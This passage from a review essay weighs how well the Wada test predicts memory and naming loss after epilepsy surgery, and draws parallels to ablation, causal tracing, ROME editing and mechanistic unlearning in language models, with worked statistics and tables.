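They counted a decline only when a score fell further than practice and measurement error would normally explain, and 38 percent of the patients met that standard. Each of the five signs helped predict decline independently of the others. Lineweaver and colleagues treat this study as support for their own doubts, because the Wada score was a weaker predictor than the side of surgery, the scan or delayed memory. But the score still improved the prediction, and the sample was larger than any of those in which it failed, which matters because a weak predictor is easily missed in a group of 60.

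An earlier report from the Georgia team had a similar result. In *Baseline Neuropsychological Memory Performance and Wada Memory Are Independent Predictors*, Loring, Meador and colleagues (2002) tested how well 44 patients recalled a story after a delay, before and after left-sided surgery. The score before surgery explained about 42 percent of the variation in how much memory changed, and the Wada asymmetry explained another 11 percent. But their forecast did not include a scan. If the asymmetry mainly reflects damage to the hippocampus, a scan might have supplied much of the same information without an injection. A single memory test is also imprecise, so adding almost any second measure of memory could improve the forecast a little.

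The largest contribution comes from Conradi and colleagues, whose 56 patients included 40 with a seizure source on the left. The team measured how well patients learned a list of 15 words, and how well they remembered it after a distraction and a delay. They added predictors in three steps:

| | Variation explained in learning | Variation explained in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Age, age when epilepsy began, hippocampal scarring | 5.5% | 12.2% |
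| Adding verbal scores before surgery | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| Adding Wada results | 41.8% | 51.1% |

The Wada results therefore explained a further 23 percent of the variation in learning and 28.5 percent of the variation in memory. (The abstract gives 38.6 percent for memory, but this does not match the totals in the paper.)

Part of the gain must be due to chance, because the final forecasts used ten predictors for 56 patients, and a formula with that many adjustable parts can fit quirks of the sample. A standard correction for the number of predictors reduces the gain for memory from 28.5 points to about 24, which is still large. Conradi and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting, and only testing the same formula on new patients could rule it out.

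More importantly, the gain came mostly from language. The Wada results in the final step included language scores for each hemisphere and whether the surgeon operated on the hemisphere that carried language. Patients who had surgery on the other hemisphere kept more of their verbal memory. Lineweaver, Stroup and their colleagues also used the side of surgery as a predictor, but they did not attribute its contribution to the Wada memory test.

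Only one of the Wada memory scores made a significant difference. Patients who remembered more with the hemisphere due for surgery had better outcomes, though by the usual reasoning they had more to lose. Conradi and colleagues note that their test combined words with pictures and faces, so the score may partly have measured nonverbal memory. The unexpected direction could also be a result of overlap between the predictors. Some had standardised coefficients beyond 1 or −1, which often happens when predictors overlap, and overlap makes the sign of any one coefficient unreliable because their effects are hard to separate.

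### Why the studies disagree

The way researchers measured decline looks like an obvious explanation. The two studies with the clearest gains, those of 2002 and 2021, used raw differences between scores, while Lineweaver and colleagues used regression-based norms. But this cannot by itself have created a Wada effect in those two studies. Let *X* be a patient's memory score before surgery, *Y* the score afterwards and *W* the Wada result. A forecast of the raw difference has the form

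*Y* − *X* = *a* + *bX* + *cW*

Adding *X* to both sides gives

*Y* = *a* + (*b* + 1)*X* + *cW*

The Wada result has the same weight, *c*, in both equations. Subtracting an expected score that depends linearly on *X*, as regression-based norms do, would only rescale that weight. But the choice of outcome measure changes the percentage of variation explained, so the 2002 figure of 11 percent and the 2021 figure of 28.5 percent are not comparable with figures from studies that measured the outcome differently. It can also change which patients count as having declined when researchers sort them into two groups.

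The studies differ more in the information they already had before adding the Wada test:

| Study | Patients | Cheaper information in the forecast | Did the Wada test add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineweaver and colleagues | 87, both sides | Side, memory tests, hippocampal volumes | For one of four measures |
| Elshorst and colleagues | 59, left | Memory tests, scan rating | No |
| Stroup and colleagues | 132, both sides | Side, memory tests, scan | Yes, modestly |
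| Loring and colleagues (2002) | 44, left | One memory test | Yes |
| Conradi and colleagues | 56, both sides | Ages, scarring, memory test | Yes, mainly through language |

The Wada test tended to improve prediction most in studies that compared it with the fewest other predictors. The choice of outcome test may also matter. Psychologists generally consider word lists more sensitive to verbal memory loss than stories, and Conradi and colleagues used a word list. Lineweaver and colleagues also gave patients a word list but left it out of the analysis because it had no regression-based norms.

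The patients also differed. The German centres gave the Wada test only when safer methods had failed to show which hemisphere carried language. The Cleveland Clinic gave it routinely, and the analysis excluded anyone without language on the left, so the language results could add nothing. The findings can both be correct, since the Wada test may improve forecasts for patients whose language is hard to locate but add little for patients with clear scans and memory scores.

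Massot-Tarrús and Mirsattari (2022), in *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation of language*, report strokes in 0.6 to 1.2 percent of Wada tests. That risk is hard to justify for a gain of two or three correct forecasts among 86 patients, as in the Cleveland study, unless the test also provides other information the surgeon needs.

### Naming, and a direct contest with functional MRI

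Researchers first judged functional MRI (fMRI) by how often it agreed with the Wada test about which side of the brain carries language. *Presurgical epilepsy evaluation and epilepsy surgery* (Baumgartner, Koren and colleagues, 2019) cites 87 percent agreement in one common form of temporal lobe epilepsy. But that comparison counts every disagreement as an fMRI error. To find out which method is better, researchers need an outcome that does not depend on either.

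Sabsevitz, Swanson and colleagues (2003), in *Use of preoperative functional neuroimaging to predict language deficits from epilepsy surgery*, used the ability to name pictured objects, which often worsens after surgery on the left. They gave 24 patients both tests before the operation. According to an account in the newsletter Neurology Alert, they retested naming six months after surgery and compared the change with that of 32 patients who had surgery on the right. A patient counted as having declined if the loss exceeded the comparison group's by more than two standard deviations. For the scan, the team calculated

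laterality index = (left activity − right activity) ÷ (left activity + right activity)

and predicted decline when the index in the temporal lobe was above 0.25, meaning that language activity was clearly stronger on the left.

Both tests predicted naming outcome. The original abstract gives functional MRI a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 73 percent, but no such figures for the Wada test. Baumgartner and colleagues supply those, 92 and 45 percent, along with the share of predicted declines that occurred, 81 percent for functional MRI and 67 percent for the Wada test. All these percentages fit a group in which 13 patients declined and 11 did not:

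| | Declines correctly predicted (of 13) | Stable patients correctly predicted (of 11) | All correct (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Wada test | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Predicting decline for everyone | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Both tests predicted decline better than the base rate. Functional MRI correctly classified four more patients than the Wada test, one whose memory declined and three whose memory did not. Even if functional MRI was right in every case where the two disagreed, an exact test for paired results gives p = 0.125, so chance could explain the difference.

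The result also depends on what counts as a decline. Neurology Alert reports that when the team required a loss of at least ten points on the 60-item naming test, the scan's specificity fell to 57 percent. Judging from the figures, the scan probably flagged the same 16 patients under both definitions, but three of them no longer counted as having declined under the stricter one.

A later multicentre study, *Prediction of Naming Outcome With fMRI Language Lateralization*, found that 56 percent of patients declined in naming. A forecast combining functional MRI with other information had a sensitivity of 96 percent but a specificity of only 44 percent, about the same as the Wada test's in 2003. The study used a different forecasting method, so this does not show that the two tests are equally good, but it does suggest that the 73 percent specificity from the first 24 patients was too high.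 Functional MRI is better suited to routine use mainly because it requires no catheter, so its forecasts need only be about as good as the Wada test's.

### Measuring what a network keeps

A raw before-and-after difference can also mislead researchers measuring collateral damage in unlearning. A network doesn't improve by retaking a test unless someone trains it on the answers, but unlearning usually involves further training, which can shift scores on the retain set whatever the model is learning to forget. A copy of the model trained for the same amount on neutral text could serve as the control, like the unoperated patients. Chance also affects the difference when researchers measure an ability with only a few questions and retest it with new ones.

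The 1995 study suggests a second kind of ablation. Switching off the component due for removal corresponds to the left injection in a patient awaiting left-sided surgery. It shows how well the rest of the network performs without that component. To imitate the right injection, researchers would leave the component running and switch off whatever else might support the ability. Comparing the two results could show how much the component still contributes. In the brain, the structure to switch off for the second test is obviously the other temporal lobe, but a network has no such matching pair. Researchers would first have to find the backup by experiment, and several partial backups might exist.

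## Failed Wada tests and the severe amnesia they were meant to foresee

Milner and her colleagues added memory items to the Wada test to find patients like P.B., in whom removing one temporal lobe could cause global amnesia, an inability to form lasting memories of any kind.

Here, a patient fails the Wada test if they remember too little after the injection on the side due for surgery. Failure suggests that the operation may cause amnesia. A doctor who trusts the result will leave the hippocampus in place, but some surgeons operated anyway.

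### Patients who failed and had surgery

The Georgia team described ten such patients in *The intracarotid amobarbital procedure as a predictor of memory failure* (1990). Each had failed either on the items shown soon after the injection or on those shown later. The surgeons still removed the hippocampus, because the patients had done well on other tests of hippocampal function. None became amnesic, though some lost memory for one kind of material. The team warned that relying on the Wada test alone could needlessly exclude patients from surgery.

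In *Does the intracarotid amobarbital procedure predict global amnesia after temporal lobectomy?*, Kubu and colleagues (2000) followed ten patients who had failed after both injections. None had global amnesia at follow-up, so the remaining temporal lobe could support memory alone, even though failing after both injections is usually taken to mean that neither lobe can. Kubu and colleagues suggest that memory may reorganise during many years of epilepsy. Drowsiness during the test could also make a patient fail on both sides.

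The largest group comes from Montreal. *Temporal Lobe Surgery after Memory Failure on Intracarotid Amobarbital Tests* (Hader, Sziklas and colleagues, 2006) describes 27 patients who had failed the memory test after the injection on the side of surgery. One developed severe amnesia but later recovered to his earlier level. Seventeen had a smaller operation that targeted the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala, so the test had silenced much more tissue than the surgeon removed.

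Lee, Loring and colleagues (1995), in *Intraoperative Hippocampal Cooling and Wada Memory Testing*, compared the Wada test with a second temporary test, which they gave during the operation itself. After removing the tip of the temporal lobe, the surgeon ran iced liquid into the fluid-filled space beside the hippocampus until the hippocampus cooled and stopped working normally. The team then tested the patient's memory. Their counts imply the following table:

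| | Cooling suggested a risk | Cooling suggested no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wada test suggested a risk | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Wada test suggested no risk | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 20 | 25 |

None of the 11 patients who failed the Wada test but passed the cooling test became amnesic. Cooling resembled the operation more closely than the Wada test did, because the surgeon had already removed the tip of the lobe and the cold affected mainly the part to be removed next.

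### A patient who did become amnesic

Permanent amnesia can follow surgery on one side of the brain. *Amnesia After Unilateral Temporal Lobectomy* (Loring, Hermann and colleagues, 1994) describes a 27-year-old man whose language was entirely on the right. After the left injection he recognised all eight of the objects shown early, but after the right injection he recognised none. On the items shown later, he scored three out of five both times.

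His ordinary memory tests seemed reassuring. He remembered words poorly and pictures normally, and since his language was on the right, this pointed to a weak right temporal lobe and a sound left one. Surgeons removed the front of the right lobe. Afterwards he could see a film with his brother and not remember it the next day, and he solved the same magazine puzzles again without noticing. More than three years later he was still amnesic. A scan then measured his left hippocampus at 1,456 cubic millimetres, compared with an average of 2,055 in the team's other patients with right-sided surgery.

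The man's results on the early objects were a correct warning of his amnesia. But three other patients in the Georgia series had a pronounced asymmetry in the same unfavourable direction and did not become amnesic after surgery. These four patients don't show that the risk is one in four, since the man was written about because he became amnesic.

Loring and colleagues also reviewed the older reports and found few convincing cases of lasting amnesia. In 1957 Walker had estimated that 10 to 15 percent of patients had memory problems after the operation. Others later used this figure to validate Wada results, although Walker was counting impairment milder than amnesia. If 10 to 15 percent of patients failed the test, it would seem accurate by that figure, but nearly all its predictions of amnesia would be wrong.

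### Verification bias

These groups are small partly because a failed test usually counts against surgery. When a failed test stops the operation, nobody can observe whether surgery would have caused severe amnesia. Statisticians call the resulting distortion in the test's measured accuracy verification bias.

Take the earlier invented group of 1,000 patients, and suppose that the 20 at risk would become amnesic if they had surgery:

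| | Would become amnesic | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the test | 15 | 196 | 211 |
| Passed the test | 5 | 784 | 789 |

Now suppose that surgeons operate on everyone who passed but on only a fifth of those who failed, chosen at random. The hospital's records then contain these patients:

| | Became amnesic | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and had surgery | 3 | 39 | 42 |
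| Passed and had surgery | 5 | 784 | 789 |

A researcher who calculates sensitivity from these records gets 3 out of 8, or 38 percent, which is half the true figure of 75 percent. Specificity appears to be 784 out of 823, or 95 percent, but is actually 80 percent. The records still give the correct risk after each test result, 7 percent after a failure and 0.6 percent after a pass, because the surgeons operated on everyone who passed and a random sample of those who failed. If nobody who failed had surgery, the records would not show the risk after a failure.

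The records also do not show how the test affected the 169 patients whom it kept from surgery. Twelve of them avoided amnesia, and the other 157 went without an operation that would not have made them amnesic.

In practice, surgeons operate on patients whose other results are reassuring, as the Georgia surgeons did in 1990. If surgeons had for this reason turned away the three patients who became amnesic, the records would show about 40 failed tests and no amnesia, and the test would look worthless. The good outcomes in patients who failed therefore show that amnesia is far from inevitable after a failure, but the patients whom surgeons turned away may have been at greater risk.

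A second report on cooling, *Intraoperative Thermal Inactivation of the Hippocampus*, by Lee and colleagues (1995), describes 33 patients whom earlier tests had marked as at risk. The team cooled the hippocampus in each of them. The other side supported memory in 21 patients, and surgeons removed the hippocampus in 18 of them. In the other 12, the result was poor or the team had to abandon the test, and surgeons removed the hippocampus in only two. No patient became amnesic. Cooling may have identified the patients in danger, but the outcome would have been the same if none of the 33 had been in danger.

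Screening affects studies of milder memory loss too. Lineweaver and colleagues call the Cleveland patients "a highly screened sample". Between 18 and 28 percent of these patients declined, depending on the measure, compared with 35 to 45 percent in earlier studies. The researchers think better selection may explain the difference, though their memory tests may also have been less sensitive.

The obvious remedy is to operate whatever the test result, but doctors could hardly justify this for patients with signs of damage on both sides, who are the people the memory test was for. *Memory outcome following left anterior temporal lobectomy* (2015) describes a hospital that, from 1996 to 2002, never refused surgery because of a Wada score. But all its patients had scarring in the left hippocampus only, and their other findings agreed, so the right side was probably healthy.

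### Injecting a different artery

The usual Wada injection goes into the internal carotid artery, which feeds much of the frontal and temporal lobes, but much of the hippocampus gets its blood from the posterior cerebral artery. *Can the Wada test evaluate mesial temporal function?* used SPECT, a scan that traces blood flow, to see where the drug acted. The hippocampus remained active in more than 60 percent of patients. In some people, the posterior cerebral artery receives its blood mainly from the carotid, so the drug can reach further back. Zijlmans, Huibers and colleagues (2012) call this a foetal-type posterior cerebral artery in *The contribution of posterior circulation to memory function*.

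A carotid injection can therefore give a wrong result in two ways. It silences areas that the surgeon will leave alone, which may make a patient fail needlessly. It may also spare the hippocampus, which could let a patient pass who should have failed.

The first error matters most before laser surgery, which spares most of the temporal lobe. Doctors at Emory University therefore gave patients who failed the carotid test a second, smaller injection directly into the posterior cerebral artery. *Memory outcomes of selective laser amygdalohippocampotomy patients* (Rogers, Willie and colleagues, 2017) describes five people who recognised fewer than four of eight objects on the first test, passed the second and then had laser surgery. None became amnesic. Memory declined mildly in two of them and stayed stable or improved slightly in the other three.

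*Selective Posterior Cerebral Artery Wada Better Predicts Good Memory and Naming Outcomes* (2024) later reported a larger comparison. Of 13 patients who failed the carotid test, only one also failed the posterior cerebral test. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show which test was right, because nearly everyone would also pass the posterior cerebral test if the injection were too weak to disturb memory.

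Nine patients had laser surgery after passing the posterior cerebral test, and none suffered a catastrophic loss of memory. Another patient failed the carotid test, passed the posterior cerebral test and then had an open left anterior temporal lobectomy. That patient's memory declined severely and did not recover, a result the paper calls "near catastrophic".

### What nine good outcomes rule out

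If each patient's risk is *p*, the chance that nine patients all escape is (1 − *p*)⁹. This falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28

So nine good outcomes out of nine are compatible with a risk of up to about 28 percent, using the usual one-sided 95 percent limit. The limit falls slowly as the group grows:

| Patients, none of them amnesic | Highest risk not excluded |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
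| 10 | 26% |
| 27 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The ten patients of 1990 and the ten of 2000 therefore each leave room for a risk of about one in four.

The 2024 paper reports a much more impressive figure for the laser patients, p < 0.004, but it tests the result against a risk of 50 percent. At that risk, the probability that all nine patients would avoid amnesia is 1 in 512, which doubles to 0.0039 in a two-sided test. The result is therefore evidence that fewer than half of patients become amnesic, which was already clear. If the true risk were 10 percent, all nine would avoid amnesia 39 percent of the time, and if it were 2 percent, 83 percent of the time.

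The paper also credits the posterior cerebral test with a high negative predictive value, meaning that patients who pass it rarely become amnesic. Almost any test has this property when the outcome is rare. If 2 percent of patients become amnesic, a coin toss would have a negative predictive value of about 98 percent. To learn whether the test separates safe patients from unsafe ones, doctors would also need outcomes for patients who fail it, but Emory does not offer those patients laser surgery. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that the test's predictive validity "cannot be determined" for this reason.

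The contrast between the two operations depends on one patient. If exactly one of these ten people was going to decline severely, whatever the operation, there was a one in ten chance that it would be the one who had open surgery.

Naming provides better evidence, because some patients did get worse at it. Naming declined after the open operations, all of which removed some of the temporal lobe's outer cortex, but not after laser surgery, and the difference was statistically significant. Few patients had trouble naming objects during the posterior cerebral injection, which, like laser surgery, left the language areas working.

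### Matching the test to the removal

A failed carotid test may be a false alarm for one operation but not for another. *Intracarotid amobarbital memory protocol* argues for keeping the test at hospitals that perform the traditional operation, because it better imitates the effects of that surgery. The base rate of memory loss also varies by operation. Drane, Willie and colleagues found in *Superior Verbal Memory Outcome After Stereotactic Laser Amygdalohippocampotomy* that patients kept more verbal memory after laser surgery than after open surgery, so a test validated on open-surgery patients could give too many warnings for laser patients.

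In a neural network, an ablation can match permanent removal exactly, whereas a drug can only approximate surgery. Setting an attention head's output to zero during a run has the same effect as permanently setting to zero the weights that pass its output on. The ablation therefore shows what the altered model will do, at least until someone trains it further.

Most unlearning methods, however, train the model further, which can slightly change weights in many layers. Ablating one head then misses most of what will change, much as a carotid injection can miss the hippocampus. If the method will adjust only a few of a layer's weights, ablating the whole layer is likely to exaggerate the collateral damage, because it disables much that unlearning would leave working.

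Researchers can compare ablation with unlearning more closely by letting the unlearning method change only the weights of the ablated component, and by running the method on a copy of the model whatever the ablation showed. Even then, ablation removes everything the component does, whereas training may change its response to the forget set and leave its other functions almost unchanged. A closer test would switch off only the part of the component's activity that the method is expected to change.

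## Causal tracing and the success of edits to stored facts

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must hold that fact somewhere in its weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a test for locating such a fact, and ROME, a method for rewriting it there. Researchers can use the two together to check a localisation test against a later permanent change, as epilepsy clinics do with the Wada test. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made this comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, apparently for the first time. Most of their edits replaced a fact with a falsehood, which is not unlearning, but some of their variants come close to unlearning.

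### Blurring a fact and restoring part of it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has separate activations for each one. Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same sentence. In the first run, the researcher saves the activations and records the probability of the right answer. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so that the model can no longer identify it. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the subject is "The Space Needle", and the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In the third, the researcher adds the same noise but copies the saved activations back into one place and lets the later layers continue from there.

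tracing effect = P(right answer with the subject blurred and one place restored) − P(right answer with the subject blurred)

To compare facts, researchers divide this effect by the total drop in probability that the noise caused. If restoring one place brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.47 (an invented figure), the effect would be 0.469 out of a loss of 0.922, or about 51 percent.

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Earlier research had suggested that MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge, so Hase and colleagues restored only MLP activity, in five neighbouring layers at a time.

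Causal tracing restores activity to a damaged run, whereas ablation removes activity from an intact one, so the two can give different results. Suppose two layers each carry a fact independently. Restoring either one brings the answer back, but ablating either one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both layers at once, ablating either one destroys the answer, and restoring only one does not help. Tracing is therefore a little like the Wada injection on the side opposite the planned surgery, which shows what the side due for surgery can do without the other. The comparison is loose because tracing damages the input with noise and leaves every part of the network running.

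### How well tracing predicted edits in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights in 28 layers, and 652 facts it already completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time, trying nine layers.

ROME treats part of an MLP as a lookup table. When the model reads "Space Needle", a certain pattern of numbers (the key) enters this part and another pattern (the value) comes out. ROME searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the weights so that the old key produces it. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

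edit score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) ÷ (1 − P(new answer) before)

If tracing shows where to edit, scores should be higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits went very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers it was close to zero. The team also calculated how much of the variation in scores, across all facts and layers, each piece of information explained:

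| Information used | Variation in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once a researcher knows which layer ROME will edit, tracing adds 0.1 percentage points, so it has almost no incremental validity.

These figures are weaker evidence against causal tracing than they seem, because ROME rarely failed. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. Nearly all of the 94.7 percent must therefore come from the difference between the last layer and the others, and at layer 6 the scores varied too little for any test to predict them.

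Tracing also added little for outcomes where the layer explained less of the variation. When the team scored ROME on reworded prompts, the layer explained only 27.9 percent of the variation, and tracing added 2.4 points. When they confined ordinary fine-tuning (a little further training) to one layer, the layer explained 75.6 percent and tracing added 0.2 points.

The finding concerns individual facts, whereas Meng and colleagues had averaged the traces of many. Their average pointed to the early and middle layers, and ROME works well there. But individual traces vary widely, and many peak outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit GPT-J. Choosing the layer from each fact's own trace would have worked no better than always editing the same layer. Even for the 74 facts whose traces pointed clearly to a few layers, tracing added only 0.2 points.

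Individual traces also depend on wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced one fact, the Eiffel Tower's location, in another model, GPT2-XL. They used three phrasings, and the traces pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20. The paper gives only a handful of such examples. Hase and colleagues used the same wording for the trace and the edit, so sensitivity to wording can't explain their result, but it would weaken any forecast about a fact that people can ask for in many ways.

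### Erasure, and a test closer to ablation

Knowing where a fact lies might help more with removing it than with replacing it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried fact erasure, in which they lowered the probability of the right answer without supplying another. Of all their tasks this is the nearest to unlearning. They also tried fact forcing, in which they blurred the subject, as in tracing, and changed the weights until the model gave the right answer anyway. Such an edit has little practical use, but it resembles tracing more than any other. The table shows the percentage of variation in edit success that they could explain:

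| Task | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning five layers | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Erase the fact | ROME | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Erase the fact | Fine-tuning five layers | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Force the fact | ROME | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Force the fact | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from fact forcing. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. For erasure, tracing added at most 0.3 points with any of the four editing methods, and at most 0.5 points on reworded prompts. Erasure in this experiment meant only that the right answer became less likely immediately after the edit. Nobody trained the models further to see whether the facts came back.

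In one robustness check, the team replaced tracing with a measure much closer to ablation. They ran the model on the intact sentence, set the MLP outputs for the subject to zero in five neighbouring layers, and recorded what share of the right answer's probability was lost. This share predicted ROME's success no better than tracing did, with a correlation near zero across layers. The check is the most direct evidence here on whether ablation works as a predictor, but the team compared it with success at inserting false answers, not with erasure, and ROME's near-perfect scores again left little variation to predict.

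Ablation and tracing can agree closely and still both predict poorly where edits will work. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of from left to right. They traced facts, and separately zeroed the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject in ten neighbouring layers. The two tests ranked the layers almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream. When Park and Jo then edited facts at different layers, the tracing results matched the success of edits very well in LLaDA (0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33), where edits still worked in later layers after the tracing effect had faded.

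The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo compared the average trace at each layer with the average success of edits there, using different facts for the traces and the edits, so their correlations don't show whether one fact's trace predicts the success of editing that fact. The windows of layers also overlap, which makes neighbouring results similar and a correlation of 0.98 weaker evidence than it seems. Park and Jo chose where to edit by trying edits at different layers, not by using the traces.

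### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 15 to 19 add a total of 5 points of support for "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 9 points for "Paris" would outweigh that support and leave those layers unchanged. Tracing would correctly locate the fact in layers 15 to 19, and the edit at layer 6 would still succeed. Hase and colleagues state the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

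They find this surprising because swapping whole layers of a transformer badly damages it, so where information enters should matter. But ROME searches for an output from the chosen layer that will produce the new answer, given everything the later layers do with it, rather than inserting the information in its usual form.

Edited facts do seem to take an unusual route through the model. Benz and colleagues looked at which words ranked highest in the running total after each layer of GPT2-XL. When they asked for Elon Musk's birthplace, the first hint of South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. This is a single example, but *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) compared successful and failed edits across several methods and found a consistent pattern, in which attention in the middle and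 later layers contributed most to promoting the new answer. An edit to an MLP can therefore succeed through components that the edit did not change.

Overriding a fact fails as unlearning because the old answer may remain in the weights. The main GPT-J result shows that a researcher can overwrite a fact without finding it, but leaves open whether finding it helps to remove it. The erasure results are more relevant to removal, though an edit can also lower an answer's probability by adding something elsewhere in the model that offsets the answer.

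### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often edit the component that a localisation test picked out, see the behaviour change as expected, and conclude that the test was right. How much this proves depends on how often the same edit would have worked elsewhere. Suppose that edits succeed 99 percent of the time at the layer that holds a fact and 96 percent of the time at other layers, which is close to ROME's average scores. A success then multiplies the odds that this is the right layer by 99/96, or about 1.03. If edits at other layers succeeded only 10 percent of the time, a success would multiply the odds by almost ten.

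*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that comparing edits at chosen and random locations can easily mislead. Earlier researchers had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B because activity there best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the output of these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch then ran what seems to be the control a localisation claim needs, making the same kind of edit to 16 random heads and repeating the experiment 16 times with different heads. The chosen heads did far better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

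They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and the chosen ones did about as well as an edit that could use every head in the model. They also drew 24 heads at random and edited them one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the edit to the whole model, and the earlier test would have picked none of those five heads.

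The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the researchers used the same measurements to choose the heads and to design the edits. Where those measurements were noisy, the edit was poor, even if a better edit to the same head would have worked. A fair control therefore has to optimise the edit separately for each location. Truthfulness is a broad tendency and may be easier than a single fact to steer from any location, but ROME's success at almost every layer of GPT-J suggests that the problem applies to facts too.

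Surgeons could never run this control, since they cannot remove healthy tissue for comparison.

### Looking a fact up and getting it out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) argues that localisation can help if it targets the right mechanism. Recalling a fact takes at least two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in its early layers add information about the athlete, such as their sport. The paper calls this fact lookup. In the extraction stage, later components carry the information to the end of the sentence and turn it into an answer.

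Causal tracing measures only the effect on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues class it as output tracing. It can pick out components that extract the answer as readily as those that look up the fact. If unlearning then disables extraction, the model stops answering one kind of question but keeps knowledge that another kind may still retrieve. An ordinary ablation score has the same problem because it also depends on the final answer. Wada memory scores have a similar weakness after left injections, which also disrupt language.

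To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on facts about which of three sports 1,567 athletes play. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers in which the probes' accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two. Probes need a small set of possible answers, so for the more varied CounterFact collection, which Hase and colleagues also used, Guo's team worked backwards from the answer, first finding the components that acted directly on it and then the MLPs that fed those components.

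The team then trained each model to lose or change facts while allowing only the selected weights to move. The selections from output tracing, fact lookup and random choice all contained the same number of weights. In one experiment, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player and keep the other athletes' sports. The table shows how often they still answered "basketball" for those players, first with the sentence used in training and then in a multiple-choice question:

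| Weights that training could change | Training sentence | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Attribution patching (a faster approximation of tracing) | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% |

The danger of testing only with the training sentence is clearest for attribution patching. Unlearning looked completely successful on that sentence, but the model still chose the right sport three times out of four when the format changed. All the versions kept at least 98 percent of the other athletes' sports, and their scores on a general knowledge test differed by less than two points.

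Training on random components barely removed the fact even in the original format, so its 82.2 percent result is little evidence of whether forgetting carries over to a new format. Training all the weights, which involves no localisation, is a better control. Fact lookup did 8.6 points better than training all the weights and 74 points better than causal tracing. In this experiment, most of the difference between the two localisation methods came from the harm done by causal tracing, and much less from any benefit of finding the lookup layers.

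The 11 percent is also below the 25 percent that a model would score if it knew nothing about these players and guessed evenly among the four sports on offer. Because every fact in the forget set had the same answer, a model could satisfy the training by learning to avoid the word "basketball". The low score may therefore partly reflect suppression.

Another experiment avoids this difficulty. The team edited models to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, drawn from all three sports. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new answer at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing or without localisation.

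To test relearning, the researchers retrained these models on the true sports of half the reassigned athletes and then asked about the other half. If the edit had removed the knowledge, this retraining should not help a model answer about the other half. Models edited after causal tracing recovered up to 63 percent of the original answers for those athletes, compared with about 20 percent for models edited at the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give 33 percent, so the 20 percent is not evidence that knowledge returned.

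Probing gave similar results. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited after causal tracing, but they were least accurate on models edited at the lookup layers.

### Where the advantage disappeared

All the choices of weights did about equally well on the sentences used in training. This agrees with Hase and colleagues, whose main score also came from the prompt used for the edit. The advantage of the lookup layers appeared only when Guo and colleagues changed the question format or tried to restore the knowledge.

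In the relearning test, models edited without localisation, or at random components, had results close to those of models edited at the lookup layers. The contrast between 63 and 20 percent is therefore mainly evidence against causal tracing. Relearning results did not distinguish the methods in the other tasks either. When the team had changed the sport of all the players in one group to golf, every version relearned the original sport completely, which is expected when a single answer covers the whole group. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7 percent.

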